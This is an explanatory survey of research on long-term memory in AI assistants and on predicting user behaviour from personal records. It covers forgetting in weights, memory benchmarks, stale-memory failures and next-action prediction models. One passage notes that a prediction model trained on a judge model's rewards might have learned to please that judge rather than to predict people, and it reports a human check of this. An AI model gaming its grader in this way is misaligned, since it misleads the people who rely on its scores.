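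In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in a model with four billion weights. They taught it twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C, then asked about the first nineteen. When training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When training used 24 varied examples per fact, including questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly.

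A further experiment showed that how well the model remembered an earlier fact depended on how it was trained on later ones. The model still answered 44% to 48% of questions about the earlier fact after ten varied lessons, but only 8% to 9% after ten repetitive ones, regardless of how the researchers had taught the earlier fact. Even when repetitive training left the model unable to answer any question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that teaching the fact had given the original statement. Some of the apparent erasure is therefore a failure to use information the model still holds.

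Methods that protect old knowledge can fail to correct facts that have changed. In the comparison of eight methods, self-distillation, which uses the previous version of the model to train the next, was the only one to finish three unrelated tasks with no score below its starting point. But it did poorly at learning facts that had changed on Wikipedia from month to month, and its score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A personal assistant needs to do both. If a user moves her trip from July to September, the assistant must update the date and retain what it knows about the rest of her life.

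### Facts in the weights are harder to use

Even when a fact survives, the model may not be able to use it in a new way. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, give the example of a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle". It learns to answer "Who did Plato teach?" but generally not "Who taught Aristotle?" If the sentence is in its context, it can answer both.

The researchers tested this by training models from scratch on facts about 1,000 entities. The training data stated the relations in both directions, except for 200 reversed statements that were left out. The models recalled the forward versions and could reverse a statement in their context, but they scored close to zero on the missing reversals. When the researchers put the relevant text into the context, mixed with irrelevant passages, the models did very well.

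The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats that were not hungry ignored food in a maze, but rushed to it when researchers put them back hungry. Lampinen and colleagues found that artificial agents were much worse at this. Agents that had often passed certain objects in a simulated maze performed poorly when one of those objects became the goal. Retrieving past episodes helped, though performance stayed far from perfect.

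These gains are an upper estimate for a product, because the researchers guaranteed that a relevant passage was present and a real search may miss it. The models also needed training examples of using information in context. Without them, a model with retrieval scored only about 12% on the reversals.

O'Neill and colleagues found that varied training can help a model use facts in its weights more flexibly, but someone has to anticipate the kinds of use. If a user says that Maya is replacing Tom on the Leeds account, the training examples might include "Who handles Leeds now?" but omit "Who can tell Maya how it used to work?" If the fact is kept in a note instead, the model can read it and infer the answer when the question comes up.

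### The cost of personal weights

Storing a 50-megabyte adapter for each of a billion users would take 50 petabytes, or 50,000 terabytes, not counting the cost of serving them. A 2,000-token text profile takes roughly 8 kilobytes, so a billion profiles would fit in about 8 terabytes.

Smaller adapters reduce the storage needed to personalize a model for each user. The private adapters that Sui and colleagues tested had 4.19 million numbers each, so storing one for each of a billion people would take 8.4 petabytes. LINEUP needs 16 bytes per person, or 16 gigabytes for the same billion people, plus about 150 megabytes of shared weights. Storage is no longer an objection at that size, but the system still has to consult the user's history.

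Training takes computing power as well. If updating one adapter took a minute on one processor, updating a billion every day would keep about 694,000 processors busy all day. Servers would also have to load the right adapter for each request. A provider that replaced its base model would usually have to train every adapter again, whereas the new model could read the old notes immediately.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the memory of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as stored text, summaries and searches. Those descriptions include no weights trained for individual users, so as of late 2026 personal weights appear to be a research method, although a company could use them without saying so. Training a shared model on many people's conversations is different, because every user gets the same new weights.

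### Notes or weights?

One view is that notes and a long context will be enough. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent can adapt without retraining by storing and reusing experience. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports that a written playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised Qwen-32B's success rate on three-step chains of Gmail tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. The weights did not change, and a person could read and correct the playbook.

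As notes accumulate, the system has to search them, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that stale and low-quality entries gradually dominate the results. It also argues that ever longer contexts will hit a bottleneck on long tasks.

The opposing view is that lasting competence requires changes to the weights. In the Gmail test, the smaller Qwen-8B completed no chain longer than one step before training. After training on a stronger agent's successful runs, it completed 40% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step ones. This doesn't show that changing the weights works better than using notes, because the two methods were applied to different models and Qwen-8B learned from the stronger agent's runs instead of its own experience.

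Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Cortex*. In their method, a model writes questions that a piece of text would help answer, then answers them with the text in its context. A second copy of the model learns to reproduce those answers without the text, using a small set of added weights. After 50 factual edits in sequence, a 14-billion-parameter model kept 88.9% of the improvement that the text had given it, and 99.8% of its performance on unrelated questions. If the text had raised accuracy from 10% to 90%, the model would score about 81% without it. AlphaEdit, an earlier editing method, kept only 22.7% of the improvement.

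Cortex weakens the claim that forgetting makes it impractical for a model to learn by changing its weights. It doesn't yet show that an assistant could learn about a person this way, because a year of conversation contains far more than 50 facts, and many of them change. The method also depends on predicting which questions the user will ask, so notes are still safer for dates, plans and allergies. The case for changing the weights is stronger for style and skills, where there may be no single passage to retrieve.

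## How well do assistants remember over months?

Suppose an assistant holds a year of conversations with the user who moved her Singapore trip from July to September and can't sleep without air conditioning. It could pass some of these checks on its memory and fail others:

- **Recalling a fact.** She asks which country she is visiting, and it answers Singapore.
- **Following a preference.** She asks for hotels, and it leaves out those without air conditioning, although her question doesn't mention it.
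- **Noticing a change.** It plans for September.
- **Admitting a gap.** She asks which airline she chose, which she never told it, and it replies that it doesn't know.
- **Acting on the memory.** She tells it to block out the trip in her calendar, and it enters the September dates.

Most published scores come from tests in which the assistant answers questions about a stored history. These tests cover recall well, but they cover preferences and gaps unevenly and don't cover action at all.

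### Three question-and-answer tests

LoCoMo, from 2024, uses long conversations between pairs of invented people. According to *AMA* (2026), the version that most developers run has ten conversations, averaging 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens each. Of the 1,540 questions, 841 need one fact, 282 combine several, 321 concern time and 96 need outside knowledge as well. A 200,000-token context window could hold about twelve conversations of average length, so a model can answer by reading the whole conversation, and a high score doesn't show that it needed a memory system.

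*LycheeMemory V2* (2026) puts the full LoCoMo set at 1,986 questions. Developers usually leave out the 446 adversarial ones, which mainly test whether a system can detect that no answer exists. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) attributes this to the lack of support for these questions in most rival systems. A typical LoCoMo score therefore provides no evidence that a system will say when it doesn't have an answer.

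*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers had a model play the user and mention the relevant facts in passing. For instance, the simulated user might mention while asking for help with car insurance that she bought a car last month. A question could be "When did I buy my car?" The researchers hid these sessions among unrelated ones, in a history of about 115,000 tokens or a longer one of 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens. Some answers draw on as many as six sessions, and some depend on facts that the user later changed. Thirty questions have a false premise, so the assistant should decline to answer them.

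In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) argue that histories made by joining unrelated chats are too easy to separate into their parts. Their test, BEAM, has 100 continuous conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens. A model plans a fictional user's life, with dates, relatives and a career, and other models then write the dialogue. The 2,000 questions cover ten abilities, including putting events in order, spotting contradictions and following an instruction given much earlier. For most abilities, human annotators split the ideal answer into separate points, and a grading model scores the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. The response's overall score is the average across the points.

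Mem0, the company whose extraction software came up earlier, released a new algorithm in April 2026 and reported these scores in Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026*:

| Test | Length of history in tokens | Mem0's own score |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | about 16,600 | 92.5 |
| LongMemEval | about 115,000 or 1.5 million | 94.4 |
| BEAM | 1 million | 64.1 |
| BEAM | 10 million | 48.6 |

These are the highest scores in the company's comparison of rival products. They leave little room for improvement on LoCoMo and LongMemEval but a lot of room on BEAM, where the score falls as the history grows.

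Assistants handle preferences less well than facts. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds cases in which an earlier remark limits what counts as a good answer to a later question, but the question doesn't mention the remark. As the conversations got longer, models' recall of isolated facts held steady, their recall of events spread over time declined gradually, and their ability to keep to the implied limits collapsed.

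### Why sellers' scores disagree

Mem0's comparison lists LoCoMo scores of 92.5 for its own product, between 80 and 83 for Zep, 74.0 for Letta and 52.9 for OpenAI's memory. These scores come from different experiments. Letta's experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small model, and stored the history in ordinary files. The published table still has the instruction "confirm sourcing before publishing" beside OpenAI's score.

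Mem0 lists many reasons why two honest runs can produce different scores. A system that retrieves 50 memories is more likely to include the right one than a system that retrieves 10, though it uses more tokens. A stronger model gives better answers from the same memories, and a lenient grading model raises every score. Some developers count a success when the system retrieves the right memory, and others only when the final answer is correct. According to Mem0, the wording of the prompt around the memories affects accuracy more than the retrieval layer does. If so, a ten-point gap between two products may have little to do with their memory.

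Independent researchers can remove some of these differences. Omri and colleagues tested ten systems with the same answering and embedding models and a limit of ten retrieved entries. They still had to adapt several systems, for example by rewriting Mem0's extraction prompt to suit tasks it wasn't designed for, and concluded that a perfectly equal comparison is impossible. Independent tests are more useful for comparing kinds of design than for deciding which product is best.

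### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory separately on each of its three aims: carrying context forward, following preferences and staying current. One of its sample questions is "What would I need to buy to use TTL for my underwater photography setup?" TTL is a system that sets a flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it uses what it has stored about the user's camera, waterproof housing and two flash models to name a compatible part.

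OpenAI compared three versions of ChatGPT's memory, which were the saved notes of 2024, the notes combined with early dreaming in 2025, and the 2026 system built on dreaming. It reports that the newest system did better on all three aims, and calls the gain on questions affected by the passage of time "substantial". OpenAI used its own tests and compared only versions of its own product, so the results don't show how ChatGPT compares with other assistants. The three aims also don't include admitting when the user never said something.

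### Acting on a remembered fact

An assistant that can state the new date of a trip may still put the old one in a calendar. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a test of whether agents act correctly on facts from earlier sessions. Agents work through series of four to six sessions in customer support, IT operations or personal assistance. In one session, the simulated user establishes a fact, such as an agreed refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. In a later session, the agent must use the fact in a tool call. The software checks that the fact appears nowhere in the later session's input and that no tool can reveal it, then judges success by the final state of the simulated records.

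Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier session, but 83% to 100% of those that didn't. With memory, it completed 55% to 100% of the dependent tasks that required a single fact. Memory helped the model the way a client's files help an accountant, who has the same general skill without them but can't do some of the work. The test doesn't measure how often real work depends on such facts, because Mishra and Mishra chose the proportion of dependent tasks.

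In the hardest tasks, the user changed the fact before the agent had to use it:

| What the agent received | Tasks completed, across the three domains |
|---|---|
| Full transcript of earlier sessions | 95–100% |
| Facts, overwritten when they changed | 75–100% |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 70–100% |
| Both the facts and retrieved passages | 50–80% |
| Retrieved passages only | 35–70% |

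Retrieval did badly because it returned the old and new values together without marking which was current. Adding retrieved passages to the fact store brought back the outdated values the store had removed.

The agents also failed to use facts they had. Retrieval supplied the current value in 55 of the hardest tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In many of the other 25, the agent may have chosen an outdated value shown alongside the current one. Agents also failed when no facts had changed. When a task needed several facts at once, the tool calls of agents with a full transcript lacked at least one necessary value in up to half of the cases. The true failure rates are probably a little lower, since a human check found that the scoring software sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted. Mishra and Mishra saw the same general pattern in a smaller check with Claude Sonnet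 5, a much newer model.

Question-and-answer tests show a similar gap. Ding and colleagues describe a benchmark that tracked individual facts through memory systems. The results showed that agents often answered wrongly even when they had retrieved the right fact, and that retrieval was not the main bottleneck.

### When an outdated memory is worse than none

In MERIT, an agent without memory was certain to fail, so even a poor memory could help. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting in which an agent without memory sometimes succeeds. A simulated agent receives 160 tasks, chooses a tool for each and learns whether it worked. The tasks come in four phases of 40. In the first phase, the same tool keeps working for a given kind of task. Conditions change slightly in the second, the accepted tool switches without warning in the third, and the original conditions return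 in the fourth. The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times with different random tasks.

Append-only memory, which keeps every record active, did well until the switch. In the reversed phase, its success rate fell to 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory. The agent kept following old records to a tool that no longer worked.

Letting the newest record replace the old one didn't help, and the success rate was again 0.21. Because this version recorded only successes, the agent had to succeed with another tool to replace the outdated record, but that record kept it from trying one.

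The repair, called TEPA, learns from failures as well. It files each record under a key, such as the kind of task, and counts the later outcomes that support it (s) or contradict it (f). It then estimates how far to trust the record:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws a record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if the record's recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. The second rule matters most after a long run of successes. A record with ten successes and no failures has a q of 11/12, or 0.92, and would need 25 failures to fall below 0.3. But if the agent looks at the last three outcomes, two failures are enough, because one success in three is 0.33. Withdrawn records go to an archive, and the system can reinstate them if conditions change back.

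With this repair, the agent succeeded in 95% of tasks in the reversed phase, equivalent to two failures in 40. When Zhou and colleagues removed the withdrawal step, success fell back to 21%. Results were almost identical when the agent ran real tools on real files.

They also derive a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that the system retrieves an outdated record, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of the memories that are still correct. Memory is worse than none when

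ξη > b

If the system retrieves an outdated record for 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, memory causes errors in 30% of tasks. In that case, if correct memories raise success by only 20 percentage points, the user would be better off without memory.

The agent in these experiments was a fixed program that can't discount what it retrieves, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a language model. But *When Memory Lies* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, which had to cross a simulated world with deadly squares. When it relied on an outdated map, it succeeded in 14.4% of attempts and died in 74.4%, compared with 28.8% and 28.0% when it had no map. Removing the outdated entries raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points, though the filter had advance information about which entries were wrong.

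Personal preferences are a harder case for TEPA. In another simulation, an old user profile conflicted with recent feedback. After the preferences reversed, an assistant with append-only memory succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for one with no memory. A version of TEPA that tried out new records before adopting them reached 87%, but over the whole experiment it did no better than having no memory.

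TEPA also depends on knowing which records are about the same thing. The experiments supplied clean keys for matching records, whereas a user might write "let's do the autumn instead". When 20% of the keys were wrong, success in the main test fell from 95% to 78%. TEPA also scored lower than append-only memory on an outside benchmark, with 4% against 8% when the task required linking several facts, and 0% against 35% on a very long version with single facts.

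Many systems have trouble with facts that depend on other facts. If a user moves from Leeds to Bristol, for example, her dentist and usual takeaway probably change too. Ding and colleagues report a 3% success rate in one test of whether memory systems carry a change through to dependent facts.

### Simple baselines that beat memory systems

A memory system worth having should do better than pasting the history into the context window. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests this on six kinds of work in which experience helps. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, using as few queries as it can. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

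The researchers ran each system with and without its accumulated experience. They define gain as the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, out of a possible 100, has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best result was a gain of 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plain history in its context. With GPT-5.4, the plain history gave a gain of 20.1% and Mem0 gave 20.2%. A notepad that the model maintained for itself gave 7.8%. ACE, which maintains a written playbook of lessons, gave 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as the plain history.

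Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory. With GPT-5.4, however, plain history and Mem0 are better described as tied on gain, since their results are well within each other's margins of error. The sequences also contained only tens of tasks, and several years of plain history with one user would not fit in the context window.

Ding and colleagues cite this result along with several others. One study found that memory's harm shows up only when researchers control which past experiences the agent can reuse, so ordinary tests can miss it. Another found that replaying old episodes helps agents little, because irrelevant episodes use up the context. In a third, keeping an outdated conclusion without its source was worse than having an empty memory, because the agent could no longer correct the conclusion.

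The clearest evidence of decline over time comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave coding agents full control of a memory while the agents worked on visual puzzles, and measured accuracy over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best point with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
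| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Every model improved at first and then lost ground. Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its starting point, and two models ended below theirs.

The decline occurs even when the experience is good. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 33 puzzles that it could already solve at least once in ten attempts. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. Consolidating everything at once did less damage than repeated updates, and agents that kept the raw episodes did about as well as those that wrote lessons from them. Puzzle-solving lessons are more abstract than facts about a person, so a personal record may decay more slowly. The experiment is still relevant to products that rewrite their memory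 in the background, and it supports keeping the original conversations.

Rewriting can destroy facts as well as lessons. *PACMI* (2026) compares systems on questions about current facts, past facts and outdated assumptions. A system that used a model to rewrite memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because rewriting had erased the earlier values. In *StaleBench* (2026), a model checked the five nearest stored facts whenever a new statement arrived and could keep, rewrite or delete each one. Outdated answers fell to 1.3%, but the model also deleted unrelated facts, and the search could no longer find any version of 13% of facts.

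### How long a span have tests covered?

BEAM's longest simulated conversations would amount to about five and a half years of chat at 5,000 tokens a day. DolphinBench, a newer test that Mem0 describes, comes closest to testing an assistant's work over such a span. It has 600 tasks in which agents use tools, with simulated histories of several years, but few systems have published results on it.

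Tests with people using a real product are much shorter. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people chat with ChatGPT over three to six sessions and then ask one of 97 questions in a new session. With GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 58% correctly, compared with 92% when the same model read the whole chat history. The evaluations took at most two weeks, and OpenAI has since replaced that memory system.

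The first step in the argument, that a long record improves prediction, depends on the record still being usable after months. The evidence that assistants remember explicitly stated facts is good for histories as long as LongMemEval's and weaker for histories of millions of tokens. The evidence is mixed for facts that change, where results depend heavily on the design, and weak for implied preferences and reliable action. None of these tests follows a real user for months and checks the assistant's memory against what happened in the user's life.

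## Can a record of behaviour predict what a person does next?

An assistant may remember that its user is flying to Singapore in September but fail to predict that she is about to check the hotel's cancellation terms. The argument for persistent memory depends on predictions like this. They are easy to test with a record of behaviour. Researchers give a model the record up to some moment, have it predict what the person did next, and compare the prediction with the rest of the record.

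Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, define the task for phones and computers. They divide a person's activity into events, each with a short description such as "snoozes alarm" and sometimes a screenshot. At time t, the model receives the last k events and can search a store M of earlier ones. It then predicts the next h events:

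êₜ₊₁, …, êₜ₊ₕ ~ p(· | eₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, eₜ, R(Mₜ))

Here e is a real event, ê is a predicted one, R(Mₜ) is the material the model retrieves, and p is the probability the model assigns to each possible continuation. The store holds nothing from after time t.

In the main experiment, the model saw the last 16 events (k = 16) directly, could search weeks of earlier activity, and forecast the next 8 events (h = 8). An event covers about 15 seconds, so the model saw about four minutes of phone use and forecast about two. The results therefore can't show whether a record helps to predict what happens two months later.

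### Training on one person's phone use

The data came from Screenomics, a project that captured continuous screenshots from adults' phones. Shaikh and colleagues chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day over 28 days in March and April 2021. A model that reads images turned 1.9 million screenshots into 359,219 described actions. These descriptions contain errors, so the prediction model had to predict a somewhat inaccurate record of what people did. For computer sessions, machine-written descriptions made without keystroke data, which the phone recordings also lacked, had an average agreement of 0.60 with human ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

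That model, LongNAP, uses Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Suppose a researcher has just opened some critical reviews of her paper. LongNAP first writes a short guess, for example that she may revise the paper. It then uses the guess to run a keyword search of its memory, which stores past events with the reasoning the model wrote about them at the time. The search might return notes that she puts off writing, prefers the messaging program Slack and divides tasks among her collaborators. LongNAP reasons again with these notes in its context, and predicts that she will scroll through her experiment results, open Slack and message her co-authors.

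LongNAP learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. It makes four attempts at each prediction, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compares them with what the person did and gives each a reward from 0 to 1. If the rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, their average is 0.35, so training makes the choices in the 0.6 attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely. The reward applies to the whole attempt, including its searches, so the model also learns what to search for. During training, its search queries shrank to about ten tokens, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube". LongNAP saves the reasoning from the best attempt in its memory.

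The researchers trained a separate version of LongNAP for each of the 20 people. They trained it on the first two weeks of that person's data, used the third week to check progress, and tested it on the fourth.

### How good are the predictions?

The same judging model scored the test predictions:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, recent events only | 0.18 |
| Qwen, with retrieved history | 0.20 |
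| Qwen, fine-tuned on the person's actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, recent events only | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with retrieved history | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

In one recording, for example, a user switched back and forth between a cricket match and a dashboard of machine-learning experiments. A predicted sequence that had him switching at the right moments but clicking on some of the wrong things scored 0.72. One that had him open both the match and the dashboard but drift off into YouTube comments scored 0.52. One that had him stay with the cricket, never reach the dashboard and end up in his email scored 0.15. LongNAP's average of 0.38 lies between the last two scores.

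The researchers count a prediction as well aligned if it scores at least 0.5. A single prediction from LongNAP was well aligned 17.1% of the time. When it made 20, at least one was well aligned in 36.3% of cases. The similarity of the 20 predictions to one another also gives a measure of the model's confidence. In the most confident tenth of cases, a single prediction was well aligned 25.9% of the time. That may be good enough for loading a page in advance, where a wrong guess does little harm, but an assistant that sent messages on this basis would usually send the wrong ones.

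LongNAP had an advantage over the other methods because it was trained on rewards from the same model that later scored it. It could have learned to write predictions that this model rates highly, as well as to predict what people do. To check, two of the researchers compared predictions in pairs. They preferred LongNAP in 79% of its comparisons, Gemini with retrieved history in 58.5% of its comparisons, and the fine-tuned model in 29.5%. The ranking is probably real, but the exact size of the gap is less certain.

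Searching a person's history and adding the results to the prompt, which is roughly how most assistants use memory, helped surprisingly little, raising Gemini's score by 0.01 and Qwen's by 0.02. Retrieval helped more once the model had learned how to search. For five of the users, removing the search from LongNAP lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.32, and removing the written reasoning lowered it to 0.30.

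LongNAP's scores for individuals ranged from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two most predictable people used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. Gemini scored 0.42 for that person without any training, and LongNAP raised this only to 0.46. The gain was much larger, from 0.24 to 0.39, for someone who looked at houses during the day and moved between social media apps at night. A personal record adds little when the next action is easy to guess from the last few minutes.

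### What does a person's own record add?

A model might predict well from patterns in how people in general use their phones. To measure how much carries over from one person to another, Shaikh and colleagues trained a single LongNAP on ten people and tested it on five others. It scored about 0.26 on average, compared with 0.23 for Gemini with retrieved history. For two of the five people, it did no better than Gemini.

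Versions trained on those five people individually had averaged 0.38, and untrained Qwen scored about 0.16. Training on strangers' data therefore accounted for a little under half of the improvement, and training on the person's own data accounted for the rest. This split is approximate, because the baselines' scores for the same people also differ between the two experiments. It may also understate what the personal record adds, since the model trained on strangers' data could still search each new person's history.

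Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, tested how much a personal history helps a model predict behaviour. Their benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains three months of watching, searching and shopping records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. In one experiment, a model predicted actions such as liking a video, using the user's own history, no history or another person's. The researchers measured the probability that the model would rank a case in which the user acted above one in which the user didn't, which would be 0.5 by chance. It was 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with none and 0.49 with another person's, so almost all of the model's ability to predict these actions came from the user's own record.

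When a record of someone's behaviour gives too little guidance, models simulate what Chen and colleagues describe as a positive average person. They overestimate how often people will like, share or buy, and they write politer messages to customer service than real customers do. They also make people too similar. Among real users, behaviour varied about 0.29 times as much within one person as between people. For simulated users, the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so the simulated users were hard to tell apart.

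A record of choices can also be more informative than a person's description of herself. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied 19 computer scientists using a program that writes reports from research papers. Before each report, the program proposed up to eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the user ticked the ones she wanted. This produced 8,103 choices over five weeks. GPT-5 then had to predict which actions each person had ticked:

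| What GPT-5 received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The user's own past choices | 0.683 |
| Rules that a model inferred from those choices | 0.631 |
| Rules that the user wrote about her ideal system | 0.603 |
| The same number of past choices, from all users | 0.600 |
| Only how often the user ticks actions | 0.592 |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 0.497 |

F1 combines the share of predicted ticks that were real with the share of real ticks that the model predicted. Balepur and colleagues calculated it separately for ticked and rejected actions, then averaged the two scores. Predictions based on the users' own rules scored no higher than predictions based on other people's choices. Even rules inferred from a user's choices left out some information that the choices contained, which is another reason to keep the original record.

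Five months later, 18 of the participants repeated some of their choices. Their new choices predicted their old ones with an F1 of 0.672, and GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same cases. So on average the model predicted these people about as well as they predicted themselves. But some people were much more consistent than others (one scored 0.945 and another 0.434), and GPT-5 still had room to improve on the consistent ones. Some participants had good reasons for changing their choices. One first asked for a definition of fall detection because it suited the report's audience, then rejected it because he already knew what a fall was. A model could not tell from any history of earlier choices who was going to read this particular report.

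The study also tested whether the record leads to better actions. A model wrote suggestions for ten new questions per person, using different sources of information. People accepted 85.7% of suggestions based on their past choices, 81.7% based on the question alone, 74.1% based on their own rules and 68.2% based on their research papers. The four-point advantage of past choices over the question alone was close to the margin of error, and using people's rules or papers made the suggestions worse.

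### Learning to read the record

Giving a model more of a person's record often doesn't improve its predictions. When Chen and colleagues increased the context from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens for 66 users with long histories, predictions did not consistently improve. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall on OmniBehavior. Three people with a searchable display of the same material averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks, so the histories contained evidence that the models missed.

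*PraMem* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has the model practise predicting a user's actions. Any past moment can serve as an exercise, because the record shows what the user did next. In each round, the model sees a short stretch of history and uses a written list of lessons to predict the next action. It then compares its prediction with the real action and proposes changes to the list. Some lessons describe the user, for example that she tends to save products as favourites before buying them. Others are warnings about the model's own mistakes, such as considering only recent events.

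Two checks remove bad proposals. First, the model rewrites the history to show a different pattern. If the proposal still seems to fit the rewritten history, the model drops it, since it can't have come from the real one. Second, the model invents seven scenes similar to the real one and drops the proposal if it is enough to pick out the real scene, since it is then too specific to be useful elsewhere. Every five rounds, the system adopts changes that several proposals support, so one odd purchase is unlikely to become a rule.

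After 80 rounds for each user, PraMem predicted yes-or-no actions on OmniBehavior with 84.7% accuracy and an F1 of 31.6 out of 100. With only recent history, the same model had an accuracy of 73.5% and an F1 of 24.7. Giving it up to four times as much history lowered accuracy to 68.4% and left F1 almost unchanged at 24.6. Mem0, the extraction system from earlier sections, had an accuracy of 74.7% and an F1 of 26.4.

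The F1 scores are low because the actions are rare. Suppose a user likes 10 of 100 videos. A model that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate but useless, and its F1 is 0. A second model that predicts 20 likes and gets 5 right is 80% accurate. A quarter of its predicted likes are real and it finds half of the real ones, so its F1 is 33. PraMem's scores are close to the second model's, so a model can be much better than its rivals and still be wrong about most of the likes it predicts.

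Most of the gain came early, with accuracy at 79.0% after 10 rounds, 83.5% after 40 and 84.7% after 80. The puzzle-solving agents in the previous section did worse as they kept rewriting their lessons, but PraMem kept improving, perhaps because it tested its lessons against real actions and required agreement before changing them. Without the agreement rule, F1 fell to 28.8. The same lessons raised the accuracy of a smaller Qwen model from 63.8% to 75.6%. The drawback is the computing time for 80 rounds of practice per user, although this can run in the background.

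Models can also learn to interpret one person's history by training on other people's data. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSimulator*, trained an eight-billion-weight model on about 9,900 examples from 200 Kuaishou users who were not in the benchmark. Its OmniBehavior score rose from 30.82 to 41.40, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 40.49. Training it on the correct answers alone raised the score only to 31.62. The larger gain came from examples that also included reasoning about the user's interests, tiredness and mood before the answer. When the researchers removed the step that infers a user's current state from her history, a smaller version's F1 on yes-or-no actions fell from 28.80 to 19.65. All the data came from one platform and the same three months, so the skill might not transfer to another app or another year.

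### Years of clicks

Recommender systems provide evidence from much longer records and far more people. Pinterest, a site where people save images called pins, used to rank its home page mainly from each user's last few hundred actions. *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement that uses a history of around 10,000 actions, with a maximum length based on two years of activity. For each pin it might show, the system finds similar pins in the user's history and gives the ranking model 192 past actions in total.

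In tests on past data, a model that used recent actions was 8.92% better at selecting pins that users went on to save than a model with no action history. Adding the long history raised the improvement to 13.31%. In a live experiment, the new system, which also included a change to the training method, increased saves by 6.35% and reduced the number of pins users hid by 12.80%. When tested alone, the training change accounted for about half of the reduction in hiding but had no clear effect on saves, so most of the increase in saves probably came from the longer history.

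These results suggest that a personal record adds something to general knowledge of people. Pinterest trained its model on data from 182 million users, which included extensive information about how people generally use the site, but an individual's older actions still improved the model's predictions.

An advertising system at Yandex, the Russian search company, has to choose an advertisement within a few hundred milliseconds. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use a long record of behaviour within that limit. A large model reads up to 8,192 past events in advance and stores the result as a list of numbers, which a small model combines with the user's latest actions when she opens a page. This recovers 72% to 80% of the quality of a model that reads the whole history when the page opens. In live tests,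 the company's main ranking measure rose by 2.77% and revenue by 2.26% for search advertisements, while on its wider network they rose by 2.1% and 0.43%. Gains of this size matter to a company that shows millions of advertisements, though one user would hardly notice them. The tests compared complete systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the longer history.

All of these models keep learning from recent data. Goel, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, show what can happen when a model stops. They combined Amazon reviews from 54 million people across every product category, trained models on a sample of reviews from before 2020, and tested them on both earlier and later behaviour. For SASRec, a widely used recommender, these are the percentages of cases in which the next product was among its top ten suggestions:

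| | Before 2020 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 34.1 | 6.2 |
| New people | 26.2 | 6.7 |

The model's score fell by about eight points when it was tested on new people and by 28 when it was tested on a later period. People may not have changed that much between the periods. SASRec represents each product only by an ID number, so it can't connect a brand launched in 2022 with anything in its earlier training data. The later test also covered every subsequent product, while the earlier one covered only each person's last. But the model received each person's new reviews as the later test went on, so an up-to-date personal record was not enough to make up for outdated general training.

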